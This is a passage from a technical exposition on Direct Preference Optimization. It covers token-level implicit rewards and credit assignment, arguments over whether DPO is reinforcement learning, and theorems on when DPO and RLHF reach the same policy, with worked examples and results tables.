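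Both responses in a comparison start from the same prompt, so $V^*(s_0)$ drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula. $V^*(s_0)$ is the same quantity as $\beta\log Z(x)$ in the bandit derivation, which was 0.103 in the three-response example. The token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole response, and replacing $\pi^*$ with a trainable model gives exactly the DPO loss, so training and code stay the same. The second derivation adds a meaning for each token's share of the implicit reward.

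### What a token's implicit reward measures

Suppose a response has two tokens. Relative to the reference model, training has raised the log-probability of the first by 2.0, making it about 7.4 times as probable, and lowered that of the second by 0.5, making it about 0.6 times as probable. With $\beta=0.1$, the per-token implicit rewards are 0.20 and −0.05, so the response's implicit reward is 0.15.

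According to the equation for $r(s_t,a_t)$, a token's implicit reward under the optimal policy equals its true reward plus the change in value that it causes. This is the token's advantage, which PPO estimates with a separate network. Suppose an explicit reward model gives the two-token response a score of 0.25 at the end and nothing before. If the prompt has a value of 0.10 and the state after the first token has a value of 0.30, the first token's advantage is 0.20. The second token's advantage is the final score of 0.25 minus 0.30, or -0.05. The optimal policy's log-ratios thus distribute one final score over the tokens responsible for it, which reinforcement learning researchers call credit assignment.

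Comparisons between finished responses cannot distinguish these two ways of assigning the reward. One gives 0.25 at the end, and the other gives 0.20 and then −0.05. Their totals differ by the prompt's value, which is the same for every response to that prompt. More generally, potential-based shaping adds $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to every token's reward, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of a response. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that it also leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, and that every group of equivalent rewards contains one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. DPO can therefore represent any per-token reward up to shaping, if both responses start from the same prompt and run to the end.

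This doesn't guarantee that training finds the right split. The loss on a single pair depends only on the totals, so token rewards of 0.05 and 0.10 give the same loss as 0.20 and −0.05. Other responses that share the first token can determine the split, but real datasets contain few of them, and the split then depends on how the network generalises. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) proves a related result, assuming that a response's reward is a linear combination of token rewards. There too, the accuracy of the token rewards depends on the quality of the training data.

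### Lemma 1 and how much it implies

Lemma 1 of *From r to Q* states that, in the token-level decision process, reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. The Q-function is computed from the reward by starting at the ends of the tree of possible responses, where no future reward remains, and working back to the prompt one token at a time. The reward is recovered from the Q-function by solving the Bellman equation for it. The proof relies on the tree structure because, if a policy could return to an earlier state, the backward calculation would have no fixed starting point. Earlier versions of the correspondence covered more general problems but needed a discount factor to shrink future rewards, and RLHF usually omits that factor.

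So any language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. As in the bandit derivation, this holds even for an untrained network, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues warn that the reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved". Adding the same constant to all the logits at one position also changes the rewards without changing the policy. For example, adding 1 to the Q-value of every possible second token raises the second token's reward by 1 and lowers the first token's by 1, which is another case of shaping.

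*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives the soft Bellman equation from the chain rule of probability, which gives the probability of a text as the product of its token probabilities. On this derivation, Lemma 1 describes a property of all models that write one token at a time, however they were trained, so the lemma alone is not enough to show that DPO is reinforcement learning.

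*Supervised Optimism Correction* (2025) applies the same idea to models without preference training, treating a pretrained model's logits as an implicit Q-function. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises a stronger result that also identifies the reward. If the training text came from near-optimal experts, next-token prediction solves a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. The result depends heavily on this assumption, and much of the text that language models learn from was not written by near-optimal experts.

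### The inserted-error demonstration

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested their token-level interpretation on Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They also used the interpretation to explain why preferred responses often become less probable during training.

The main demonstration uses a Reddit post by someone who had named a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 in an interview, received an offer of $38,000 and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers took a correct summary of the post and made a second version that changed the offer to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. They then coloured each token by its implicit reward. The two false details stood out, while the other tokens kept similar rewards in both versions. The second error stood out even though it followed the first,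 which the researchers considered a promising sign that the model could combine lessons from different training examples. An appendix shows the same pattern for a "busted knee" in a summary of a post about running and an "iPhone" in one about video cameras.

These pictures show that a DPO-trained model can concentrate its implicit reward on an error, but three posts are too few to show how often it does. The researchers didn't count missed errors or correct tokens that the model marked down, and they didn't compare the colouring with another method's. The salary error was also obvious, since 250k contradicts the figure in the post. The researchers called the evidence qualitative and asked for a large-scale study, but *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that the paper "demonstrated" token-level credit assignment.

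A localised pattern can also arise without DPO. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compared the token probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct under two prompts, one with a user's preferences and one with an empty profile. The differences were concentrated on tokens related to those preferences, although the model's weights were the same under both prompts.

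### Later tests of credit assignment

Later examples are less favourable. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) plots the token rewards for one held-out pair of responses. DPO gave low rewards to several wrong tokens, but its rewards were otherwise almost uniform and missed subtler differences. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows a school mathematics problem in which the largest DPO rewards fell on line breaks, in both the correct and the incorrect solution, while key amounts such as "$7" and "$133" received little. Both papers propose a rival method, and both share the original demonstration's weakness of relying on selected examples.

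In a quantitative test, Chen and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model with DPO, froze it, and used its token rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning. They compared these rewards with those from a conventional reward model, which scores whole responses, and from their own Q-RM, a separate network that scores tokens without also having to generate text. They trained with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm. The table gives the percentage of problems each policy solved at the first attempt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

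| Training | Reward | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | none | 63.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | whole response | 66.3 | 27.2 |
| PPO | DPO token rewards | 68.7 | 27.4 |
| PPO | Q-RM token rewards | 72.2 | 33.0 |
| REINFORCE | whole response | 67.6 | 29.6 |
| REINFORCE | DPO token rewards | 68.5 | 26.6 |
| REINFORCE | Q-RM token rewards | 72.1 | 34.5 |

DPO's token rewards beat the whole-response reward on GSM8K. On MATH they did not improve on the starting model, and with REINFORCE they did worse than the whole-response reward. The DPO model was better than Q-RM at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, yet the policies trained with it were worse. A model can therefore rank whole responses well while dividing the credit among their tokens badly. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the reward among tokens, because the three reward models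 were also trained differently. A cleaner test would compare one DPO model's token rewards with their sum, given at the end of the response.

In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) tracked token rewards throughout DPO training instead of examining a finished model. They found that the tokens with the largest implicit rewards early and late in training overlapped by only 56%, and that the ranking settled gradually. They suggest that the rewards on punctuation and line breaks reflect an early stage of training. Rewards also fluctuated most where the reference model's next-token prediction was most uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between uncertainty and reward variance.

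Their method weights each token in the DPO loss. A small network calculates the weight from the current size of the token's implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a reward model called ArmoRM choosing the training pairs, the method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison with GPT-4 Turbo, from 40.8% for ordinary DPO to 50.6%. When the weights were calculated once, after a short warm-up, and then frozen, the win rate was only 41.2%. Token rewards from later in training therefore seem to contain useful information that the early ones lack. But the same model's score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers out of ten, fell from 8.2 to 6.9, and its responses grew longer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that, because of shaping, the reward can be split among tokens in more than one way, and better benchmark results don't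 establish that the heavily weighted tokens determined the labellers' choices.

### Beam search

The token-level derivation also predicts that searching for the highest reward is the same as searching for the most probable text under the optimal policy. Some systems improve a language model's output by exploring several continuations and keeping those with the highest reward so far plus the estimated value of what follows. This normally requires a reward model and a value function. Substituting the DPO expression for the reward, with the reference term counted as part of the reward, makes the intermediate values cancel again. This leaves the value of the prompt plus $\beta$ times the log-probability of the continuation under the optimal policy. The prompt is fixed, so its value doesn't affect which continuation scores highest.

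Beam search does this approximately. At each step it extends a fixed number of partial responses, called beams, and keeps the most probable results. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues applied it to DPO models trained with three values of $\beta$, and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with the human-preferred ones for 256 held-out posts. Using five beams instead of one raised win rates by 10–15%, which they considered comparable to published gains from search with a trained value function.

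With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and win rates fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. The researchers interpreted this as over-optimisation of the learned reward. The decline fits their account of beam search as a search over a reward. The initial gain is weaker evidence for that account, because they report results only for DPO models. Beam search might also have improved summaries from the supervised starting model.

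## Arguments over whether DPO is reinforcement learning

*From r to Q*, by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, presents DPO as an "inverse Q-learning algorithm", but near the end it states that "DPO does not train a policy to maximize reward". Both can be true because a model can represent the solution to a reinforcement learning problem even if it was never trained to increase a reward. Whether DPO is reinforcement learning therefore depends on what the term means.

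"Reinforcement learning" can mean the problem of how to act to collect the most reward, the methods people use to solve it, or the field that studies both. People who have the problem in mind can argue that DPO is reinforcement learning because its derivation starts from the RLHF objective. The argument against this is based on methods, since DPO code contains a classification loss and nothing that generates a response or scores it with a reward model.

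### Four tests

Definitions of reinforcement learning draw on four features, and each gives a test for DPO.

The objective test is whether training maximises expected reward. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial that follows the standard textbook definitions, write the objective as

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

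Here $\tau$ is a sequence of states and actions, $p_\pi$ is the probability of that sequence when policy $\pi$ chooses the actions, $H$ is the last time step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can reduce the weight of later rewards. If the whole response is one action, the formula reduces to the average of $r(x,y)$ over the policy's responses. In this definition the reward depends only on the state and the action, so it stays the same when the policy changes.

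The data test is whether the learner's own actions produce the data it learns from. According to Levine and colleagues, all standard reinforcement learning algorithms share a loop in which an agent observes a state, chooses an action, observes the next state and reward, and uses the result to update its policy. This trial-and-error learning forces the agent to balance actions that have worked before against untried ones that might work better.

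The signal test is whether feedback evaluates what the learner did or prescribes what it should have done. Two early controllers for balancing a pole on a moving cart show the difference. In 1964 Widrow and Smith trained theirs with a teacher that could already do the task and supplied the correct action for each situation. Michie and Chambers later gave theirs only a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track, so it had to discover which of its actions had been wrong and what would have worked instead.

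Under the algorithm test, a method is reinforcement learning if its training uses policy gradients or value functions. PPO uses both. Q-learning starts from a given reward and adjusts a value function, called the Q-function, until the two sides of the Bellman equation agree, then picks the action with the highest value. The test is a poor definition of reinforcement learning because a genetic algorithm can search for high-reward policies without either. But it is close to what engineers mean when they ask whether they need reinforcement learning.

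The table applies the tests to five kinds of training.

| Training | Maximises expected reward? | Learner's own actions produce the data? | Signal evaluates? | Policy gradients or value functions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | No, maximises the likelihood of demonstrations | No | No, each demonstration supplies the next token | No |
| Offline DPO | Only through its derivation; it minimises a classification loss | No | Yes, a label ranks two recorded responses | No |
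| Online DPO | Only through its derivation | Yes | Yes, a label ranks two of the policy's responses | No value function, but the average update has the form of a policy gradient |
| PPO-based RLHF | Yes, with a KL penalty | Yes | Yes, a score for each response | Both |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Yes, as estimated from the data | No | Yes, a recorded reward for each action | Usually |

Offline reinforcement learning fails the data test, despite its name. An earlier policy, which may be unknown, collects a dataset once, and training uses only that dataset. The new policy does not act until training has finished. Levine and colleagues recommend the approach for areas like healthcare and driving, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. Anyone who accepts offline reinforcement learning as reinforcement learning cannot exclude DPO solely because its data are fixed.

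Under the signal test, which separates feedback that evaluates responses from feedback that prescribes them, offline DPO belongs with offline reinforcement learning and not with supervised fine-tuning. A comparison label records that one response beat another, but both may have been bad, so it does not prescribe a correct answer as a demonstration does. Evaluative feedback normally depends on what the learner did, whereas an offline DPO label stays the same whatever the current policy would have written. The recorded rewards in offline reinforcement learning have the same limitation.

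### The case for

The simplest argument for calling DPO reinforcement learning is that it solves a reinforcement learning problem. With enough representative labels and a sufficiently flexible policy, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is the exact solution of the RLHF objective. On a broad definition, any method well suited to solving such problems is a reinforcement learning method, however it is implemented.

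Under that broad definition, someone who worked out the three-response example with a calculator, arriving at probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, would have used a reinforcement learning method. The field has likewise long included dynamic programming, which computes optimal policies from a known reward without trial and error. The definition is coherent, but it classifies DPO by the problem it solves and has no bearing on whether DPO trains like PPO.

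Offline reinforcement learning is a closer comparison. In a general sequential problem, an offline algorithm has to learn from recorded data how an action affects later states and rewards, and value functions help with this. If a whole response is one action, there are no later states, so an offline method only has to estimate the reward from the data and find a good policy for it. DPO does both at once, since its derivation finds the policy algebraically. The developers of Starling, an open model with 7 billion parameters, classed DPO as offline reinforcement learning in late 2023. Lambert quotes the passage in *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter.

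DPO and offline reinforcement learning also share a central difficulty, which Levine and colleagues call distributional shift. A trained policy may choose actions that are rare or absent in the data, where the learned estimates are unreliable. They note that many algorithms that can learn from another policy's data still fail when they cannot collect any of their own. A DPO policy that drifts towards responses outside its comparisons has the same problem. But an offline reinforcement learning dataset records rewards, while DPO has to infer them from comparisons.

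That inference links DPO to inverse reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues build on inverse methods that recover a reward from a Q-function. They point out that these methods still needed a further loop of reinforcement learning to optimise the policy, and that their own formulation removes it. DPO therefore keeps the reward inference but drops the step that most resembles PPO.

The Q-function reading also supports a resemblance between DPO and reinforcement learning, but it does not show that DPO performs Q-learning. Q-learning takes the reward as given and adjusts the Q-function to satisfy the Bellman equation. The token-level derivation of DPO starts from the model's logits and defines the reward as whatever makes the Bellman equation true. The equation therefore holds throughout training, even before the first update, so there is no Bellman error to reduce.

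### What an implicit reward can settle

The name "secretly a reward model" suggests a quicker argument. A DPO-trained model has an implicit reward and is the optimal policy for that reward. Reinforcement learning finds the optimal policy for a reward, so DPO must be reinforcement learning.

As both derivations showed, the premises are true of every language model, not just those trained with DPO. Suppose a pretrained model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations changes them to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With the pretrained model as the reference and $\beta=0.1$, the implicit rewards are −0.092, 0 and 0.092. The fine-tuned model is the optimal policy for these rewards, even though nobody compared or scored any responses. If the argument proved that DPO is reinforcement learning, it would also prove that supervised fine-tuning is, and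 that adding random noise to a model's weights is.

The fine-tuned model's reward has no definite scale. With $\beta=1$, the same probabilities are optimal for rewards of −0.92, 0 and 0.92; a different $\beta$ would scale these rewards in proportion. Supervised fine-tuning has no $\beta$, so the training does not determine which scale is right. In DPO, $\beta$ is part of the loss and sets how large a change in probability corresponds to a given strength of preference.

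A defender of the argument can correctly reply that DPO fits its implicit reward to people's preferences, whereas the reward of a model fine-tuned on demonstrations is a by-product. The fine-tuning loss has no term for predicting comparisons, so any success at this comes from good demonstrations.

The reply establishes that DPO learns a reward, but so does the second stage of RLHF, with the same loss, and people do not usually call that stage on its own reinforcement learning. They use the term for the third stage, which searches for a policy that scores well on the fitted reward. DPO gets its policy from an algebraic identity, without a search. By this argument, DPO differs from supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, but it is closer to reward modelling than to PPO.

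The difference matters in practice when a reward already exists, such as the share of tests that a generated program passes. PPO can use this number directly. DPO first needs pairs of programs with the higher-scoring one labelled as preferred, and the labels don't record how much better it scored. In Interconnects, Lambert asked whether preferences built from such scores would work with DPO. He wrote that if they did not, there would always be a need for an alternative based on reinforcement learning.

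In 2024, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues stated that DPO does not train a policy to maximise reward. They were considering whether the values implied by a DPO model should rise during training, as one might expect from a reinforcement learning algorithm, and concluded that the values need not rise. DPO adjusts the reward, and the policy changes with it because each implicit reward has exactly one optimal policy. They contrast this with methods that estimate a reward and then improve a policy against it, and leave open which approach performs better.

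### The case against

Opponents can cite the DPO paper's own label for the method, "RL-free". The label is weaker evidence than it looks, because it describes the procedure. DPO's inventors claimed to have removed the RL algorithm but kept the problem it solves. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues write that DPO avoids the need for an RL algorithm by using a known solution to a version of "the RL problem".

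The training process is better evidence. Offline DPO trains on recorded pairs of responses and raises the likelihood of their preference labels. The policy generates no responses during training, so training cannot reveal that an unusual answer works well or that one of the policy's habits is bad. There is also no choice between exploring and exploiting. The loss uses a fixed dataset with fixed labels, as an image classifier's does, and a programmer could implement it without knowing what a policy is.

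How much of this depends on the loss, and how much on the data? Online DPO separates the two, since it uses the same loss on fresh responses. Suppose the current policy generates both members of each pair independently, and labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model. Averaging the DPO update over pairs and labels gives, for one prompt,

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[w(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

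$$w(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)-\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\hat r_\theta(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

The first line has the form of a policy gradient, with $w(y)$ in place of the reward. Here $w(y)$ is how often response $y$ beats the policy's other responses, minus how often the implicit reward predicts it will. A response that wins more often than predicted becomes more likely.

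At the start of training, the implicit rewards are zero and predict a win rate of 50% for every response. In the three-response example, A actually wins about 48.2% of the time against the policy's own responses, B 50.7% and C 53.2%. The values of $w$ are therefore about −0.018, 0.007 and 0.032, and the update favours C most. At the optimal policy, the predictions match the true rates, so every $w$ and the average update are zero. Similarly, at the optimum in PPO, each response's reward minus its KL penalty is 0.103, so no response is better than expected and every advantage is zero.

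For offline DPO, the same algebra gives an average over the dataset's responses instead of the policy's. This is not a policy gradient, because a response that the policy now writes very often may have no weight if it isn't in the dataset. Much of the difference between DPO and PPO therefore comes from the fixed data, not the classification loss. Online DPO uses the same loss, and its average update looks much like reinforcement learning, so anyone who says DPO is not reinforcement learning because of its loss has to explain that resemblance. An objection based on the fixed data has a similar problem, because offline reinforcement learning also trains on fixed data.

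Online DPO still does not maximise a fixed reward, because $w(y)$ depends on the implicit reward, which changes with every update. The resemblance also concerns only the average direction of one step. Online DPO does show that some procedures called "DPO" pass the data test while others fail it, so the loss alone is not enough to decide whether DPO is reinforcement learning.

### The exchange of late 2023

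The question reached a wider audience in November 2023, after Lambert announced that he and his colleagues had trained a 70-billion-parameter model with DPO. His Interconnects post includes a dated list of the Twitter discussion that followed. On 21 November Raj Ammanabrolu, a professor who had worked on RLHF, argued that DPO was "not well suited to initial RLHF training on real data" because it lacked exploration or reward. Three days later Eric Mitchell, a co-inventor of DPO, defended the method with a page of modifications. The modifications addressed criticisms from Google DeepMind researchers, who had proposed a variant called IPO to reduce overfitting.

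Rafailov joined on 27 November and listed experiments that he thought people needed to run before declaring a winner. On 29 November the researcher Sasha Rush asked whether PPO was "inherently necessary" for modern RLHF. Archit Sharma, another of DPO's inventors, then posted comparisons of DPO, IPO and a version of DPO that assumes a fixed share of the labels is wrong. The three had similar win rates on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses.

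According to Lambert, most of the exchange was about which method works better, and the definition of reinforcement learning hardly came up. He framed the question as whether aligning language models requires the inner workings of reinforcement learning, such as value functions and policy gradients. This applies the algorithm test, but to whether reinforcement learning is needed rather than whether DPO counts as reinforcement learning. He deliberately left out the differences between online and offline training because he thought they would confuse a simple debate, but Ammanabrolu's complaint about exploration depends on them.

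Lambert judged the evidence inconclusive. Starling's developers saw no significant improvement from DPO in preliminary tests, but they started from a model that had already been through another form of offline preference training. Nvidia reported a slight advantage for PPO, but used a DPO learning rate that Lambert considered high compared with more successful runs.

He also answered the complaint that DPO is not RLHF by saying that RLHF is further from traditional reinforcement learning than DPO is from RLHF. This supports counting DPO as RLHF, but not as reinforcement learning, since a method close to RLHF could be even further from the traditional kind. The remark also fits poorly with the four tests, because PPO-based RLHF passes all of them, with a qualification about the KL penalty. It makes more sense if "traditional" implies a long series of decisions in an outside world.

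### Whether RLHF qualifies

Michael Panchenko argues in *RLHF without RL*, a 2024 ICLR blog post, that RLHF lacks both of those features. The model gets one reward, for the complete response, and can be treated as a direct map from prompts to responses, so RLHF is at best a contextual bandit. He adds that the main RLHF software libraries barely mention environments, which are basic components of other reinforcement learning software.

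Under this argument, RLHF is an unusually simple case of reinforcement learning, but it still counts, because the field has always included bandit problems. PPO also treats the response as a sequence when it estimates an advantage for each token, although the "environment" only appends the token to the text.

Panchenko considers his other argument more serious. In most online reinforcement learning, acting brings in new information from outside the agent. In RLHF, the policy generates the text and a reward model fitted to old comparisons scores it, so no new human judgment enters during this stage. The only information the language model did not already contain is in the preference labels, and DPO uses the same labels. He concludes that supervised learning and reinforcement learning are equivalent here in terms of information, and that RLHF is not really online reinforcement learning.

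The observation about information is correct when the reward model stays fixed, but it does not apply to the version of RLHF in which Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels on the policy's latest output. Requiring new outside information would also exclude undisputed cases of reinforcement learning. The backgammon program TD-Gammon, for example, learned by playing against itself under rules its programmer already knew. The games added no new facts about backgammon, but the program learned from them which positions its current strategy led to and how those positions turned out.

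Sampling in RLHF similarly finds the responses that the current policy tends to produce, so that training can apply the reward model's scores to them. Two procedures can therefore start with the same information and end with different policies, as PPO and offline DPO can when the comparisons omit response C. Experiments are needed to determine which policy is better.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley question whether the RLHF objective itself is reinforcement learning. They interpret the optimal policy as a Bayesian posterior, which makes the KL penalty an essential part of the goal. In their view, "reinforcement learning" is a misleading name for a procedure that approximates a target distribution.

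The mathematics gives some support to the view that RLHF is better described as Bayesian inference than as reinforcement learning. The penalised reward that PPO maximises includes the policy's own probabilities, so the reward for the same response to the same prompt changes during training. The textbook reinforcement learning objective has no such term. But maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also rewards a policy for spreading its probability, and it is still called reinforcement learning. Both descriptions apply to the same optimum, so accepting one does not require rejecting the other. If the Bayesian description is the better one, it removes a contrast between DPO and PPO, because both then approximate the same posterior, DPO by fitting comparisons and PPO by sampling responses and scoring them.

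### A common framework

In *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write that recent research has suggested that DPO "may not be a true RL algorithm", citing Panchenko's post. The post supports this only loosely. Panchenko does describe DPO as supervised learning, but he concludes that RLHF, including PPO-based RLHF, is not online reinforcement learning. His post therefore offers little support for excluding DPO but not PPO.

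Instead of a yes or no, Su and colleagues offer a framework that contains both. It begins with the policy that always picks the highest-reward response and replaces it with a softened version, which gives other responses some probability according to their reward. A further version adds the reference model and is the familiar optimum $\pi^*$ of RLHF. Algorithms then differ in where they measure the distance between the current policy and the target:

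| What the loss compares | What training must know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The policy and the target policy | The reward of each response | PPO |
| The implicit reward and the true reward | The reward of each response | DRO, a method for single scored responses |
| Differences between implicit rewards and between true rewards | Differences between rewards, or in a looser form which reward is higher | IPO |
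| Predicted and actual preferences | Which response a labeller preferred | DPO |

Su and colleagues prove that the losses in their framework share a target when the policy generates the responses and the losses treat the reference model in the same way. On this account, DPO's classification loss is a way to pursue the usual goal when only comparisons are available. This supports the argument from a shared objective, but only if the data come from the current policy, which they don't in offline DPO.

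They write an on-policy version of the preference loss as the DPO loss plus two extra terms. One arises because the dataset's responses come from a different distribution than the policy's, and the other depends on how random the labels are for the policy's responses. They conclude from these terms that offline DPO has a different target from RLHF and misses $\pi^*$.

This equation alone doesn't establish the conclusion, because two losses can differ at every other policy and still be minimised by the same one. Suppose a dataset compares A with C far more often than the policy would generate that pair, but includes all three pairs with labels in the right proportions. The extra terms are then generally nonzero, but predicting the correct preference rate for every pair still minimises both losses, and only the policy with probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 does that. The origin of the data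 changes the target when there is also another problem, such as a dataset that omits some responses or a network that cannot represent $\pi^*$.

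## Proofs: when DPO and RLHF reach the same policy

In the three-response example, DPO and RLHF reach the same policy because every pair has many labels and the policy can adjust all three probabilities freely. Theorems now give more general conditions under which the two methods agree. If any of these conditions fails, the methods can reach different policies, and real preference data violate several at once.

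### The equivalence theorems

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, treat RLHF and DPO as two ways of fitting the same labels. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the language model can represent, however long it trains, and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of rewards that the reward model can represent. Their main assumption is that $\mathcal{R}$ contains $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ for every policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$, and nothing else. They consider this a reasonable idealisation because developers usually build both models from the same network.

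The simpler theorem leaves out the reference model. It sets $\beta$ to 1 and replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which has the same effect as a reference model that gives every response equal probability. If DPO and RLHF both optimise exactly, they return the same policy.

The first stage of RLHF searches $\mathcal{R}$ for the reward $\hat r$ that makes the labels most probable. Direct training searches $\Pi$ for the policy $\hat\pi$ whose log-probabilities, used as rewards, make the labels most probable. Since the two sets match, these searches are the same, and $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$. The second stage of RLHF, reinforcement learning, then looks for the policy in $\Pi$ with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution proportional to $e^{\hat r}$. That distribution is $\hat\pi$, which $\Pi$ contains, so the second stage returns the same policy as direct training.

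The theorem with a reference model reads

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

and requires one more assumption. The target of the reinforcement learning stage is now proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\times\hat\pi$. With rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and $\beta=1$, the fitted $\hat\pi$ is 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37. Multiplying by the reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rescaling gives 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, the RLHF optimum for $\beta=1$. A network that can represent each of two distributions may still be unable to represent their product. The theorem therefore assumes realisability: $\Pi$ must contain the best-fitting policies, with and without the reference model, out of all possible policies.

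Neither proof requires the labels to be accurate or numerous. Both methods fit the same labels, so bad labels affect both equally. However, the proofs assume that exactly one solution fits the labels best. Swamy and colleagues note that if several fit equally well, the result holds for the whole set of best solutions, which guarantees much less about any single training run.

### Responses that nobody compared

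When the dataset compares only A and B, the DPO loss fixes the odds between them but leaves C's probability free. With the right proportion of labels, these two policies minimise the loss equally well:

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | RLHF objective with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF optimum | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 0.692 | 0.103 |
| Nearly always C | 0.0038 | 0.0062 | 0.99 | 0.692 | 0.045 |

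Under both policies, B is about 1.63 times as probable as A, so B's implicit reward is 0.1 higher than A's and the DPO loss is the same. But the policy in the last row scores lower on the RLHF objective than the untrained reference model, which scores 0.07. C is a good response in this example, but the DPO loss of both policies would still be 0.692 if C were gibberish.

This is consistent with the theorem of Swamy and colleagues, which holds whatever responses the data include. The data don't determine the reward model's score for C either, and each possible score leads to a different RLHF policy. If A scores 0 and B scores 0.1, a score of 0.2 for C gives the policy in the first row, and a score of 0.65 gives the policy in the last. RLHF and DPO have the same set of solutions, but a single run of each method produces only one of them, and the two runs can produce different ones.

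RLHF can reach only a narrower range of policies if the reward model's scores are bounded. For example, if the scores always lie between 0 and 0.2, the KL penalty keeps the probability of C between 0.13 and 0.53 however wrong the scores are, while DPO has no corresponding limit.

Yuda Song and colleagues turned this difference into a theorem in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024). It concerns coverage, the extent to which the data include the responses that a policy may produce. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey, summarise the result: DPO and IPO need global coverage to be sure of reaching the optimal policy, while online methods need only partial coverage. They define global coverage as a constant $C$ for which

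$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right]\le C\quad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{ and prompt }x$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that generated the responses in the dataset. Partial coverage requires the bound only for the optimal policy.

Global coverage is a demanding condition. A policy that always writes one particular response has a ratio of $1/\mu$ for that response, so $C$ must be at least as large as the number of possible responses. For the 24-token continuations in the early GPT-2 experiments, that is about $10^{113}$. A dataset sampled from a language model may formally satisfy the definition, because every response had some chance of appearing, but the guarantee is useless when $C$ is that large.

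Explanations of the theorem differ. Raheja and Pochhi attribute the advantage of online methods to exploration, since a policy that generates its own responses can find good ones that the dataset lacks. But with a fixed reward model, nobody labels those new responses, so exploration helps only if the reward model scores them accurately. Swamy and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the coverage theorem, argue more convincingly that online methods do better because offline methods cannot keep the policy close to the reference model on responses outside the data.

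Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) therefore adds an explicit KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates it from fresh samples, which need no labels. In the example where only A and B are compared, training with a very light penalty would produce the policy nearest to the reference model among all those with the right odds between A and B. That policy writes C about 22% of the time, compared with 20% for the reference model and 53% for the true optimum. The penalty rules out the policy that nearly always writes C, but it can't show that C is the best response.

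### Labels that always agree

DPO has more than one best policy when responses are missing from the preference data, and no best policy when the labels are unanimous. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023), which introduced IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), raised the second problem as an objection to DPO.

Suppose every label on a pair favours the same response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference rate of 100% corresponds to an infinite difference in reward. The DPO loss on the pair therefore keeps falling as $u$, the preferred response's lead in implicit reward, grows, so exact optimisation pushes $u$ towards infinity. Since $u$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios, that difference grows without bound, and the probability of the rejected response approaches zero.

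Raising $\beta$ doesn't prevent this. A loss of 0.01 on the pair requires a lead of about 4.6, so the log-ratios must differ by 46 with $\beta=0.1$ and by 4.6 with $\beta=1$. A larger $\beta$ therefore makes the policy move less for the same loss. But the loss can still fall further in both cases, and the limit of exact optimisation is the same policy, even though $\beta$ is meant to keep the policy near the reference model.

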